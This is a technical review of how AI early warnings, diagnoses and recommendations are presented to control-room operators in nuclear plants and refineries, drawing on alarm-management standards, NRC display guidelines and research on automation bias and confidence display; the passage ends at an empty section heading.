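# How AI outputs should be presented to control-room operators: requirements and evidence

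## What operators do and what AI adds to the control room

Operators in control rooms run power stations, refineries, electricity grids and stretches of airspace. They rarely see what they control, so they rely on screens. For decades those screens have shown measurements and alarms, which go off when a measurement leaves its normal range. AI adds warnings of problems before they occur, named causes with probabilities, and advice on what to do. Standards bodies and regulators specify how such information should look and when it should arrive, and a good deal of research bears on whether those rules suit operators.

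The first thing a visitor to a control room notices is the quiet, according to Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*. Operators work alone or in small teams, each with perhaps three or four screens, though the system behind them may hold a thousand detailed displays. A change to a setting can take minutes to show any effect. Colleagues out in the plant check whether the sensors are right. The quiet ends when something breaks. The parts of a plant depend on one another, so one failure pushes others out of range, and Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant can change 500 indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two. (Hence the limits on alarm rates in the alarm standards.)

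Operators at newer plants will rely on the screens even more. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expect operators of advanced reactors to do little by hand and to lose cues such as vibration and sound.

### A leak in a simulated reactor

In 2013 engineers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory built a prototype operator support system, software that gives operators diagnoses and advice. They connected it to a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and plant. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system would handle a leak.

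A pressurized water reactor continually draws off some of its cooling water, cleans it in a demineralizer, collects it in a tank and pumps it back. In the scenario, a pipe joint at the demineralizer starts to leak 223 gallons a minute. The plant cannot replace water that fast, so the tank level falls, and if it falls too far, the pumps may be damaged.

Without the software, a crew would see the level drop or hear the alarm, check that the reading was real, and try to work out where the water was going. They would then open AOP-016, the written procedure for excessive leakage. In the existing version, the operator decides whether the leak exceeds what the plant can replace and, if it does, shuts down ("trips") the reactor by hand. Tripping is the safe choice, but the plant loses production. Thomas and colleagues judge that, in the time available, an operator would have difficulty finding the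 leak and deciding whether anyone could isolate it.

The prototype displays a message about lost coolant before the tank level reaches its first warning point. A countdown shows the predicted time until the reactor must trip, and a progress bar runs while the software looks for a cause. The software then displays "Identified 99.9% probability of leak in Demineralizer Loop," turns the loop green on the piping diagram, and recommends procedure AOP-016, with a button that opens it. The operator turns one valve to send the water around the demineralizer and closes another, either step by step or by having the software run the sequence. A "Disregard" button dismisses the warning.

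The designers staged the diagnosis. An instructor's console triggered the fault and the software already had the fault's identity, so the 99.9% figure was part of the screen design rather than an algorithm's result. The scenario still shows what an operator might have to read, believe and act on in a few minutes.

### The four stages of the work

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) divides an operator's response into four stages, taken from an NRC method for analysing human error. The table lists these stages and the errors the paper associates with each, alongside the leak and the AI outputs that could help.

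| Stage | In the leak | What can go wrong | AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing that the tank level is falling | Missing a critical alarm among many; misreading a faulty sensor | Filtered or ranked alarms; early warnings |
| Situation assessment | Working out that the demineralizer loop is leaking | Confusing one cause with another | Diagnoses with confidence levels |
| Response planning | Choosing AOP-016 and judging the time left | Misjudging the time and responding late | Recommended actions; choice of procedure |
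| Response implementation | Diverting the flow and closing the valve | Skipping a step; operating the wrong control | Step-by-step procedure guidance |

Real crews do not move through this in a straight line. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2014), a shorter paper on the Idaho system, lists six steps. It makes validation, checking that a symptom comes from the plant and not from a broken sensor, a separate step, and it adds monitoring and recovery after the repair.

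**Alarms.** The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* distinguish filtering, suppression and prioritization as ways for software to manage a burst of alarms. Filtering removes a message altogether, suppression hides it but lets the operator call it up, and prioritization orders messages by importance. If an AI system wrongly judges the tank-level alarm to be unimportant, the operator can still call it up if it was suppressed, but not if it was filtered. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, names alarm filtering during disturbances as a possible use of AI in nuclear control rooms.

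A refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has piloted AI early warnings on a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products, where dips in steam pressure had been tripping a compressor and forcing shutdowns. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that Honeywell's software warned of five dips, 12 minutes ahead on average, and that operators used the time to switch off less important equipment. The target had been 10 to 15 minutes, but the refinery's team concluded that 15 to 25 would be better. The article gives no figures for missed dips or false warnings, both of which an operator would need to judge how seriously to take the next warning. Industry EMEA's *AI Assistant Predicts Industrial Alarms Before Occurrence* reports a shorter lead of about 5 to 10 minutes for alarms in general, from pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

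**Diagnoses.** Cho and Lee's own interface, a current example, names the most likely abnormal state and its procedure in a yellow panel. Selecting the panel opens a list of other candidates with confidence levels, and a plant diagram colours each system by how much it contributed to the diagnosis. Cho and Lee argue against giving operators a single confirmed answer, but their panel shows only one answer until someone clicks on it. They have not yet tested the design with operators.

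**Recommended actions and procedure guidance.** At Port Arthur, a second Honeywell tool uses alarm logs and process diagrams to show what operators did when the same alarm went off before. It could help new operators most, since they may never have seen the situation. Because it relies on past responses, it helps least when the plant does something it has never done. Cho and Lee's module helps operators choose a procedure by listing the conditions for entering it, marking each as true or false, and linking to the text.

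Language models could supply text at any stage. Bye raises the possibility that a language model could read the pattern of alarms and advise operators alongside their own analysis, but leaves open whether it should offer hypotheses or a final diagnosis. The choice matters because, as Bye points out, engineers can to some extent check that a conventional machine-learning model gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model's output may be made up. For nuclear process control, 94% accuracy would be far too low.

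### The basic terms

The *human-system interface* is everything an operator uses to monitor and control the plant. In the leak scenario, it includes the tank-level display, the piping diagram, the countdown, the on-screen procedure and the valve buttons.

An *alarm* signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, such as the tank-level panel turning red. The NRC's glossary defines the term more loosely, to cover any plant state that needs staff attention. That glossary is from the 2020 edition of the guidelines. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) have since written a fourth revision, and their list of updated sections does not include alarms or automation. An *alert* calls for attention but need not meet the definition of an alarm. The prototype's first message appears while the level is still in its normal range, and is initially an alert. But a countdown to a reactor trip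 runs beside it, so it is hard to say why it should not count as an alarm. AI early warnings will often be similarly hard to classify.

An *advisory output* is a diagnosis, prediction or recommendation that the operator may accept or reject. The 99.9% line and the suggestion to open AOP-016 are both advisory outputs.

*Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Here that means knowing that the level is falling, that water is escaping from the demineralizer loop faster than the plant can replace it, and that the reactor will have to trip unless someone isolates the loop. The NRC defines the term as the relationship between the operator's understanding and the plant's actual condition, so an operator can feel sure and still have very little situation awareness.

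*Transparency* is the degree to which an interface shows what an automated system is doing, why, and with what expected result. The progress bar, the loss rate displayed on the tank and the green loop all contribute to it. Following Skraaning and Jamieson, Bye distinguishes two kinds. "Seeing-into" transparency explains how the automation works internally, which Bye thinks is probably out of reach for AI. "Seeing-through" transparency gives the reasons for a conclusion in terms of the plant, and may be achievable.

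*Automation bias* is relying on an automated output in place of one's own checking. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two forms, one of which is the error of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If the leak were of a kind the software could not recognise, the software's message area would stay blank, and an operator who took this to mean that nothing was wrong might overlook a falling level in plain view. The prototype has a pulsing green circle to show that it is running, but a blank message area could still mean either that there is no fault or that the software cannot recognise it.

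In an error of commission, a person follows wrong guidance despite evidence against it. For example, the software identifies the demineralizer loop as the source of a leak when the water is escaping somewhere else, and the operator diverts the flow and waits for a recovery that does not come. Stein reports cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. In clinical studies, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11% of cases. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at catching what the automation had failed to flag, which is a concern for control rooms because they rely on crew members checking one another. Stein's subject is the review of safety documents, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a plant, though their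 direction probably does.

### Why presentation is a safety question of its own

Cho and Lee argue that a diagnosis, however good, has value only if the operator can interpret it, judge its credibility and act on it in the time available. They also give reasons to expect some wrong diagnoses: models behave unpredictably in situations outside their training, faulty instruments give them wrong readings, and a model trained on a simulator may do worse on a real plant. If nobody can rule out wrong diagnoses, the display has to give the operator a chance to spot them.

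The leak display looks weakest on credibility. Its figure of 99.9% leaves almost no room for doubt, and the screen doesn't show how often such figures have proved right. Bye separates trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, which is what the user feels, so an operator can trust a system that is wrong or distrust one that is always right. Thomas and colleagues knew that false alarms erode trust and suggested continuously showing operators how likely a false alarm is. That likelihood might rise during maintenance, when changes to equipment can invalidate what the algorithms have learned. The software handles doubt better in their other scenario, in which a pump stops. It reports that it cannot identify the cause and refers the operator to the procedure for an unexplained stop. The operator tries to restart the pump, fails, and starts a spare.

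Thomas and colleagues advise operators to wait for the software to finish before relying on its recommendation, because the answer may change. But plant conditions can worsen during the wait. In the pump scenario, the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the coolant under pressure, drops by about two percentage points a minute, so it would fall about six points during a three-minute wait. If the operator has to trip the reactor before the diagnosis arrives, even a correct diagnosis is useful mainly for the report written afterwards.

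### The kinds of evidence

Written rules record what a regulator or an industry expects, and they are only as good as the research behind them. In its guidelines, the NRC acknowledges this by citing the source of each criterion and putting some topics with too little research for detailed criteria in an appendix. Accident investigations involve real operators and real consequences, but each accident has several causes that are hard to separate, and the investigations leave out the days when the same display worked well. Designers can use theory to predict what an operator will need to know at each step, as Cho and Lee did, but those predictions still need testing.

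Laboratory experiments can identify a cause by changing one feature of a display and holding the rest constant, but they usually use a simplified plant and participants who have never run a real one. Simulator studies put working crews in front of a realistic plant, but generally involve only a few crews, who know that something is about to go wrong. What the researchers record also matters. Ulrich and colleagues showed the Idaho prototype to three licensed operators and an instructor, who liked it, but their opinion does not show how well they would have handled the leak. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* describes a later working version in a full-scope simulator.

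Only observation of systems in use shows ordinary work directly, and there is still little of it for AI. Much of it comes from vendors and their customers. When Honeywell (2025) announced the Port Arthur pilot, the refinery's general manager said only that the product "could contribute to safer operations". Serious disturbances are also rare, so there are few events to study. For one of the pilot's three predictions, which concerned the steam-cleaning of furnace coils, there was only one event.

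## What the alarm standards require

The written rules on alarms in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites come mainly from three documents. ANSI/ISA-18.2 is a US standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). IEC 62682 is an international standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA).

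IEC adapted the first edition of its alarm standard from ISA's. The current edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), includes changes from ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). In the IEC text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. EEMUA 191 contains no requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it, as ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a webinar from a maker of control systems, points out.

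Requirements worded with "shall" are binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract makes them so. The EU's Seveso III directive on major accidents requires the safety management systems of hazardous sites to cover alarm management. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance to its inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats IEC 62682 as "relevant good practice". The guidance, last updated in 2020, still cites the standard's first edition.

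The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out in November 2024 and is the newest of the three documents. IEC plans to leave its standard unchanged until 2027. ISA intended to start work on a new edition of its standard in 2023, but its catalogue still offered the 2016 edition in April 2026.

The alarm standards contain little about AI. IEC 62682 covers "model-based alarming" in less than a page. EEMUA 191 puts neural networks in an appendix on "intelligent fault detection", alongside fuzzy logic and knowledge-based reasoning. In 2021 ISA suggested AI as a possible topic for a new working group, but by the time the group met, its job was the digital transfer of alarm data between systems. Machine-learning alarms therefore come under the same rules as any others. IEC 62682 covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, whatever produced it.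 It is less clear whether the standard covers an AI tool with its own screen, and a vendor could argue that it doesn't.

### When a signal may be an alarm

Both standards define an alarm as a signal to the operator of faulty equipment, a process deviation or another abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". So something must be wrong, the operator must have an action to take, and the timing of that action must matter. The definition sets no minimum response time, but if the operator cannot act before the consequence occurs, the alarm provides no protection and the plant needs an automatic trip instead.

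Much of what appears on alarm screens fails this test. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, a blog post from the safety consultancy exida, gives examples: a message meant for a maintenance technician, a note that an automated sequence has finished a step, and a request for laboratory data. ABB also lists "pump stopped" and "valve closed", when these are normal events.

EEMUA's third edition defined an alarm more loosely, without mentioning a response, though it listed a defined response for every alarm among the aims of an alarm review. The fourth edition brought its terms into line with the standards, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), a trade-press notice.

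The standards are strict because software made alarms easy to add. Until the 1970s, according to ABB, each alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so someone had to justify it. On a modern system, an engineer can add one with a click. AI could make alarms even easier to add, because a model that monitors hundreds of sensors can generate warnings that no engineer configured.

Many AI outputs also fail the test. A prediction that a bearing will wear out next month should go to the maintenance department. A report of an unusual pattern that doesn't suggest an action gives the operator nothing to respond to. A diagnosis such as "leak in demineralizer loop" explains an existing alarm and doesn't need to be a separate one.

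### The performance figures

The table combines the targets that *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) drew from the two standards and EEMUA's third edition. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, published the paper.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 (about 2 is tolerable) | More than 2 |
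| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for, say, 24 hours) | Under 5 (standards) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80/15/5% | A large departure from this |

A plant that follows IEC 62682 must measure its alarm system's performance, but it can miss these targets without breaching a requirement. Although the standard has a clause of "performance monitoring requirements", it calls its summary of metrics "recommended" and its priority split an "example". The Safety Centre adds that the targets suit large process plants with a central control room and that other industries should adjust them.

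The figure of one alarm in ten minutes is based on how long the Safety Centre expects an operator to need to deal with each alarm. It allows about ten minutes to assess the alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement start returning to normal before being ready for the next. A flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

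A good average can hide short periods of poor performance. One per cent of a 30-day month is about seven hours, and a plant could spend all seven in flood during a single emergency and still be close to target. The Safety Centre similarly says that operators hardly need alarms while the plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

The average alarm rate also matters for AI, because the standards leave little room for extra alarms. At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator handles 72 in a 12-hour shift. A prediction tool that adds one more every ten minutes uses up the whole margin between "about 1" and "about 2", even if every prediction is right. False warnings add to that (the arithmetic is in *What theory says an operator needs to be told*).

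### Choosing and ranking alarms

Rationalisation is the review in which a plant decides which signals should be alarms. The plant first sets out its principles in a document called an "alarm philosophy", and a team then checks each candidate alarm against them. For each one that passes, ISA has the team record the setpoint (the value that triggers the alarm), the cause, the consequence of doing nothing and the operator's action. For a high-level alarm on a tank, the team might record a setpoint of 80%, a blocked outlet as the cause, an overflow as the consequence and stopping the feed pump as the action.

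Doing this for a whole plant takes a lot of work. The Safety Centre accepts that an existing site may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly, but recommends a fuller review if the proportions of alarms at each priority are far from the target. The gains can be large. ABB reports that one Egyptian gas plant went from 400 alarms in ten minutes to 8.

A machine-learning model can go through this review if its outputs are specific enough. If it detects twelve named faults, the team can write twelve entries, each with an action. If its output shows only that the plant looks abnormal, the team can't specify an operator action, and the output shouldn't be an alarm.

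IEC defines an alarm's priority by how serious the consequence is and how long the operator has to prevent it. One of EEMUA's methods for setting priority is a matrix with severity and available time as its axes. ABB concludes from the 1994 accident at the Milford Haven refinery that high-priority alarms have to be rare if operators are to take them seriously.

A team normally sets alarm priorities long before anything goes wrong, which is a weakness because the right priority can change with the state of the plant. An alarm on a spare pump may deserve a low priority on most days but a very high one when the main pump fails. A model that ranks alarms by the plant's current state could adjust for this.

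Ordinary software can already do some of this, and IEC 62682 has clauses on logic that changes an alarm's attributes as the plant changes state. Engineers can read this logic and test it case by case. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so the team has to judge it by its results on past events, few of which will be serious.

Using a model to rank alarms also fits awkwardly with how plants control changes to alarm settings. ABB lists a target of zero unauthorised changes to alarm attributes. If a model re-ranks alarms every few seconds, the plant cannot practically approve each change, so it has to approve the model in advance. IEC 62682 is compatible with this, since its outline of an alarm philosophy includes a list of approved advanced techniques. It would be sensible to treat each retraining as a change to the alarm system and review the new version before it is put into use.

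### Hiding alarms

Suppressing an alarm means keeping it from the operator while its condition is still present. The standards recognise several ways to do this. An operator can shelve a nuisance alarm, which removes it from the list until a time limit expires or someone restores it. In suppression by design, engineers write logic that hides an alarm when it would be meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. Staff can also take an alarm out of service, for example while they repair its sensor.

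The standards use "suppress" more broadly than the NRC does. But IEC 62682 has clauses on displays for shelved, out-of-service and suppressed alarms, so operators should still be able to find hidden alarms.

When a model hides alarms, the result resembles suppression by design, but without the written logic. It isn't shelving, because the operator didn't choose it and may not know about it. EEMUA 191 includes an example of a hazard study for suppression, in which the team reviews the plant's operating modes and then the alarms to be suppressed. With a learned model, the team can still decide which alarms the model may never hide, but it cannot list every circumstance in which the model will hide the rest.

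The Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms during normal operation learn to ignore them. A model trained on those operators' responses would probably learn to hide the alarms they ignored, including any they were wrong to ignore.

The least risky arrangement is for the model to propose which alarms to hide and the operator to confirm. For example, the model might suggest shelving six related alarms for 15 minutes, and the operator who confirmed this would know what was missing from the list. However, during an alarm flood, when hiding alarms would help most, the operator may have no time to consider the suggestion.

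Ranking alarms looks safer than hiding them because every alarm stays on the list, but the difference shrinks during an alarm flood. If the screen shows 30 alarms and the model ranks the important one 60th, the operator may never scroll down to it.

A plant should not let a model hide certain alarms without strong evidence that the model does so safely. HSE's guidance covers alarms that a company counts as protection against a major accident. It classes an alarm as low-integrity if the alarm and the operator's response together cut the risk by a factor of up to 10, and as a safety instrumented alarm function if they cut it by more. Both types are "highly managed alarms", which need extra documentation, training and testing. A model that can hide such an alarm becomes part of the protection, and the company would have to show how often the model hides the alarm wrongly.

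### How long the operator has

Suppose a tank's level is rising by 2% a minute. Its high-level alarm is set at 80%, and the tank overflows at 100%.

The level has 20 percentage points to climb, which takes ten minutes. But the plant doesn't respond at once. Suppose that after the operator stops the feed, the level keeps rising at the same rate for another two minutes. The operator then has to act within eight minutes of the alarm, and that is the allowable response time:

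(100 − 80) ÷ 2 − 2 = 8 minutes

An AI explanation that takes 90 seconds to read uses nearly a fifth of the 8 minutes. That leaves 6.5 minutes for noticing the alarm, checking that the reading is real, deciding what to do and doing it. Checking may mean sending someone out to look at the tank.

The share depends heavily on how fast the level rises:

| Rise per minute | Time to overflow | Allowable response time | Share taken by a 90-second explanation |
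|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 min | 18 min | 8% |
| 2% | 10 min | 8 min | 19% |
| 4% | 5 min | 3 min | 50% |
| 8% | 2.5 min | 0.5 min | More than all of it |

An automatic trip shortens the time further. In ABB's diagram of operator response, the available time ends when the protective system acts, because the operator usually aims to avoid the trip. If the tank had a trip at 95%, the operator would have five and a half minutes, and the explanation would take 27% of that time.

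Engineers could recover the 90 seconds by lowering the alarm setpoint to 77%. But that is closer to the normal level, so ordinary fluctuations will trigger more alarms.

An explanation that takes 90 seconds to read can also save time if it spares the operator a four-minute search for the cause. For that, the explanation must be right, and the operator must believe it without repeating the search. The number of alarms also matters. At the target rate of one alarm in ten minutes, an operator can read every explanation, but with ten alarms in ten minutes, reading them all would take 15 minutes. A fixed length therefore makes little sense. It seems better to put the action and the deadline first, where the operator can see them at a glance, and to leave the reasons for when there is time.

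### Whether an AI early warning is an alarm

If an AI system predicts the overflow when the tank is at 50% and the level is rising 2% a minute, the operator has 23 minutes to act, and the explanation takes less than a fifteenth of that time. The level is still normal, so it is unclear whether the plant should present the warning as an alarm.

The alternative is to class the forecast as an alert, but this also fits imperfectly. ISA's definition of an alert, which exida quotes, still requires an abnormal condition, and so far only the forecast is abnormal.

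ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012), a technical report that supports the standard, comes closest to a ruling on predictive alarming. It leaves the technique out of its scope but describes notifications from predictive models as "often alerts and not alarms", because they may lack immediate urgency or the system may be unable to handle them as alarms. The second reason reflects the limits of software at the time, not what an operator needs. ISA said it might cover the technique in a later version. Its catalogue still lists the 2012 report but now describes it as covering predictive alarming, which contradicts the report's stated scope.

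The main argument for calling early warnings "alerts" rather than "alarms" is that it protects the alarm list. Operators need to believe that everything on the list is real and needs action now. A forecast can be wrong even when every sensor is working, and the operator cannot check it by looking at a gauge. If the forecast is right and the operator doesn't prevent the problem, the ordinary alarm will sound later, so the list would contain two alarms for one event. Many early warnings also require the operator only to monitor something.

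The case for calling these outputs alarms starts from the definition of an alarm, which depends on whether the condition needs a timely response. The operators at Port Arthur had 12 minutes' warning, an action to take and a deadline for taking it. The tank's ordinary alarm gives ten minutes' warning of the overflow and nobody would call it an alert, so it is hard to see why a warning that comes two minutes earlier should be classed as one.

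When a warning is classed as an alarm, somebody also has to justify it and write down the response, and it counts towards the rates in the table above. Alerts are controlled much less strictly. exida noted that ISA-18.2 defined alerts but gave no guidance on handling them. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) has since added definitions and recommendations, but only in a technical report that supports the standard. A plant could move hundreds of messages from the alarm list to an alert list and report an excellent alarm rate, while the operator had as much to read as before.

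HSE's description of an alarm that reduces major-accident risk includes a sensor, an alarm and an operator's response. An early warning that the company treats as an alert rather than an alarm does not appear to qualify for safety credit, so the company could not use it to justify removing the ordinary alarm.

An early warning can be an alert if an ordinary alarm will still sound in time for the operator to act. The tank's 80% alarm leaves the operator eight minutes, so the early warning gives extra time to prepare, and an operator who misses it will still get the alarm. If the ordinary alarm would come too late for anyone to act, the early warning should itself be an alarm, with a named action and a record of how often it is wrong. In both cases, plants should count alarms and alerts together when they measure an operator's workload.

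## What the rules on displays and advisory systems require

The alarm standards help a plant decide when a signal may interrupt an operator, but contain little on how to word or display a diagnosis. The most detailed text on that is the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which NRC staff use to review the control rooms of nuclear plants. The 58 guidelines in its Section 9, on automation, cover both software that only gives advice and software that runs equipment.

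The EU's AI Act, guidance from Europe's aviation regulator and two general display standards cover some of the same matters in much broader terms. Of all these texts, only the AI Act is law, and it does not apply to many control rooms.

### What binds a US nuclear plant

Only laws, regulations, licences and orders bind a US nuclear plant, according to the front matter of *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, an NRC report from December 2025. The regulations are brief on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. One of them, 10 CFR 50.34(f), followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and requires a control room that reflects the state of the art in human factors. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) wants the NRC to keep it. Morrow and Hughes Green point out that a 2026 rule for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53,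 also explicitly requires human factors engineering. NUREG-0700 is guidance that reviewers use to judge whether a design meets such general wording. An applicant can depart from a guideline if it persuades the reviewers that its design works as well.

The NRC marks each guideline with a code for its source report. Most of Section 9 dates from 2015, but the nine guidelines on operator support systems (Section 9.7) all date from 1994. The NRC's 2026 edition adds a section on how a crew's displays work together and does not list Section 9 among its updates. The NRC is also working with regulators abroad on standards for AI, which its website now calls "super intelligence".

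In 1994 an operator support system usually meant an expert system, a set of if-then rules that engineers wrote with the help of specialists. A rule for the Idaho leak might say that if the tank level is falling and more water enters the demineralizer loop than leaves it, the loop is leaking. The software can print that rule, and the operator can check both conditions against the gauges. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it has learned as thousands or millions of numbers, none of which means anything to an operator. A language model is a very large neural network that produces text.

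### What the tool is doing and when to rely on it

Under Section 9.1, displays for monitoring automation should show the operator the automation's current goal, its progress, its inputs and their quality, and how reliable it is in the present situation. The NRC illustrates the need with a leaking tank. An automatic controller keeps pumping water in, so the level stays normal and the operator may not notice the leak until the pump can no longer keep up. The operator then has to work out quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed, which is easier if one display shows both.

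A controller's goal, such as keeping the level between two values, is simple to display. A diagnostic network has no such goal. The nearest equivalent is the list of faults it can recognise, which an operator would probably find more useful than a goal because it also shows which faults the network would miss. A language model will answer questions about almost anything, so its designers would have to decide what it is for and display that on the screen.

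An operator with eight minutes to act needs to know which readings most affected a neural network's diagnosis. A list of all 300 sensors the network uses is easy to produce but doesn't help, and the methods for estimating which readings mattered give only approximations. With a language model, the screen can show the readings and documents that the software supplied, but it can't list what the model learned in training and also draws on.

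Showing operators how reliable an output is is harder. The NRC suggests a colour code: green when conditions match those the designers planned for, yellow when they start to differ, and red when the operator can no longer rely on the automation. Engineers can write down a controller's limits, but a neural network's limits depend on its training data, and checking each reading separately may not reveal them. Suppose the training data covered full power with one feed pump running and low power with two. At full power with two pumps, every reading is within the range of the training data, so a simple range check would stay green even though the combination is new.

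Testing helps only where there are enough cases. If a network correctly diagnoses all 20 simulated leaks in a test, its true error rate on such leaks could still be as high as 14%, because a network that is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row. A plant could reasonably use the colour code for common situations, but for rare ones it would often have no basis for showing green. Language models need even more testing, since a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

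### Asking for reasons

Under guideline 9.3-6, operators should be able to ask for the basis of a recommendation so that they can interpret and verify it. At a minimum, the answer should cover what the output means, what event led to the present state and what the consequences are. Guideline 9.3-7 adds that a long explanation should start brief and let the operator ask for more. In the leak scenario, the first layer might name the loop and the valve to turn, and a second might show the flow entering and leaving the loop. Designers can layer explanations this way for any kind of model, but finding accurate content for the layers is difficult.

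The 1994 guidelines are more demanding. The software should supply its rules and knowledge base on request (9.7-3) and afterwards be able to list every rule it used and the event each applied to (9.7-7). An expert system can do both, but a neural network cannot meet either guideline as written because it has no rules to list, and printing its weights would not help. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* web page that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

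The software can at least record the model version, the readings the model received, its output and the time. An investigator could then rerun the case, which achieves part of what the NRC wanted from 9.7-7, but the record is much less useful to the operator on shift.

Under Guideline 9.7-1, users should be able to understand the tool's "analysis logic". This needs reinterpreting for a neural network, because an operator cannot follow its arithmetic but can learn what evidence it uses, which faults it confuses and when it tends to fail. Engineers can also add a check that operators can follow. If the network places a fault in the demineralizer loop, ordinary software can compare the water entering the loop with the water leaving it and display both figures. The operator can then test the conclusion without knowing how the network reached it.

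A language model's explanation need not match the computation behind its recommendation, because the model writes the explanation the same way it writes everything else. It might quote a rule that played no part, or a reading that doesn't exist. The model can still seem to meet these guidelines better than any other software, since it answers every question fluently and at whatever length the operator likes. A good explanation may therefore only make a wrong answer more convincing, unless each statement links to a live reading or a step in a procedure. With those links, the operator can check each statement, and the purpose of 9.3-6 is still met.

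Section 9.7 also includes a guideline that operators should be able to retrieve earlier exchanges quickly. Any software can do this, but it matters more with a language model than it did in 1994, because the model can give two different answers to the same question in one shift.

The NRC's stated reason for 9.3-6 is that operators will not use automation if they cannot understand the basis of its recommendations. That seems too simple: given the automation bias seen in cockpits and clinics, operators may well use advice they don't understand. (For whether explanations improve matters, see *What simulator studies with working operators found*.)

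### When advice may interrupt

Under Guideline 9.3-10, advice should interrupt an operator's work only for high-priority messages that matter to situation awareness or need the operator to step in. The operator should decide when to deal with everything else. Under two related guidelines, operators should not have to cancel a task to deal with the software, and the software should ask them as few questions as possible. A chat window that expects typed replies does poorly on the guideline about questions.

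These guidelines mostly concern the display, so designers can meet them whichever model they use. The weak point is deciding which messages are high-priority. If the model decides, it can give a wrong diagnosis the highest priority. It would be safer to set priorities in advance, based on how serious the consequences are and how much time operators have to respond, as plants do for alarms.

Under Guideline 9.3-12, by contrast, software should, as far as possible, monitor what operators do and alert them to likely errors, including missed steps. Simple checks, such as catching a misplaced decimal point, cause little trouble. A neural network trained on the actions of past crews could catch more errors, but it would also flag correct actions that were merely unusual, which operators take mainly in unusual situations.

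Section 9 sets no time limit for advice. When automation is about to change its own mode, the NRC wants operators to know early enough to adjust, but no similar guideline covers diagnoses. A tool that took four minutes to identify a leak would not breach any of the 58 guidelines, even if the operator had only three minutes to act.

### Stating certainty

Under Guideline 9.7-5, the display should show how certain the software's analysis is and give the rationale for that estimate. The NRC's example is a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), a type that dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s. On this scale, 0 means that the evidence points neither way, but on a probability scale it means impossible, so an operator who worked with both kinds of tool could badly misread one.

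A neural network can easily supply a number. Many diagnostic networks give each fault they know a score, then convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a fault = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the faults

If three faults score 2, 1 and 0, the display shows 67%, 24% and 9%. If they score −5, −6 and −7, which could mean that none of them fits the readings well, the display shows the same percentages, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The 67% therefore compares one fault with the others on the list, but an operator will probably read it as the chance that the fault is real.

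The rationale also needs reinterpreting for a network. In an expert system, it would be the chain of rules and the certainty attached to each. The best available rationale for a network is how often diagnoses displayed at around 90% turned out to be right in tests. The Idaho display showed 99.9% without giving a reason for the figure, so it would have met the first part of the guideline but failed the second.

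A language model can write that it is 90% sure, but there is no way to know how far to trust that figure until someone has compared such statements with what happened. Developers can also ask the model the same question ten times and count the matching answers, but this only measures consistency, and the model may give the same wrong answer each time.

The guideline calls for a figure and a rationale but sets no standard for the figure's accuracy, whatever the software. A tool that displays 95% but is right 60% of the time could pass a review of the screen alone.

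### Problems beyond the tool

The software should alert the operator when a problem is beyond its capabilities and, where possible, specify what further knowledge it needs (9.7-6). An expert system does this almost automatically, because it reaches no conclusion if no rule fits. But a network trained to identify twelve faults will output one of the twelve whatever happens to the plant, unless its designers give it a way to give no answer.

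They can make the tool decline to answer by setting a minimum score, or by adding a second model that measures how far the present readings are from the training data. Either way, they have to choose how strict to be. A strict setting makes the tool decline often, including on problems it would have got right, and a loose one lets through more confident mistakes. No setting is sure to catch an event that nobody foresaw, since there are no examples of it to test on. A network can therefore meet the guideline for some problems but is not guaranteed to meet it for all.

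A diagnostic network cannot specify what knowledge it lacks. A language model can write a plausible and possibly useful list of missing information, but it may also answer a question that it should have declined.

### Bad data and failed software

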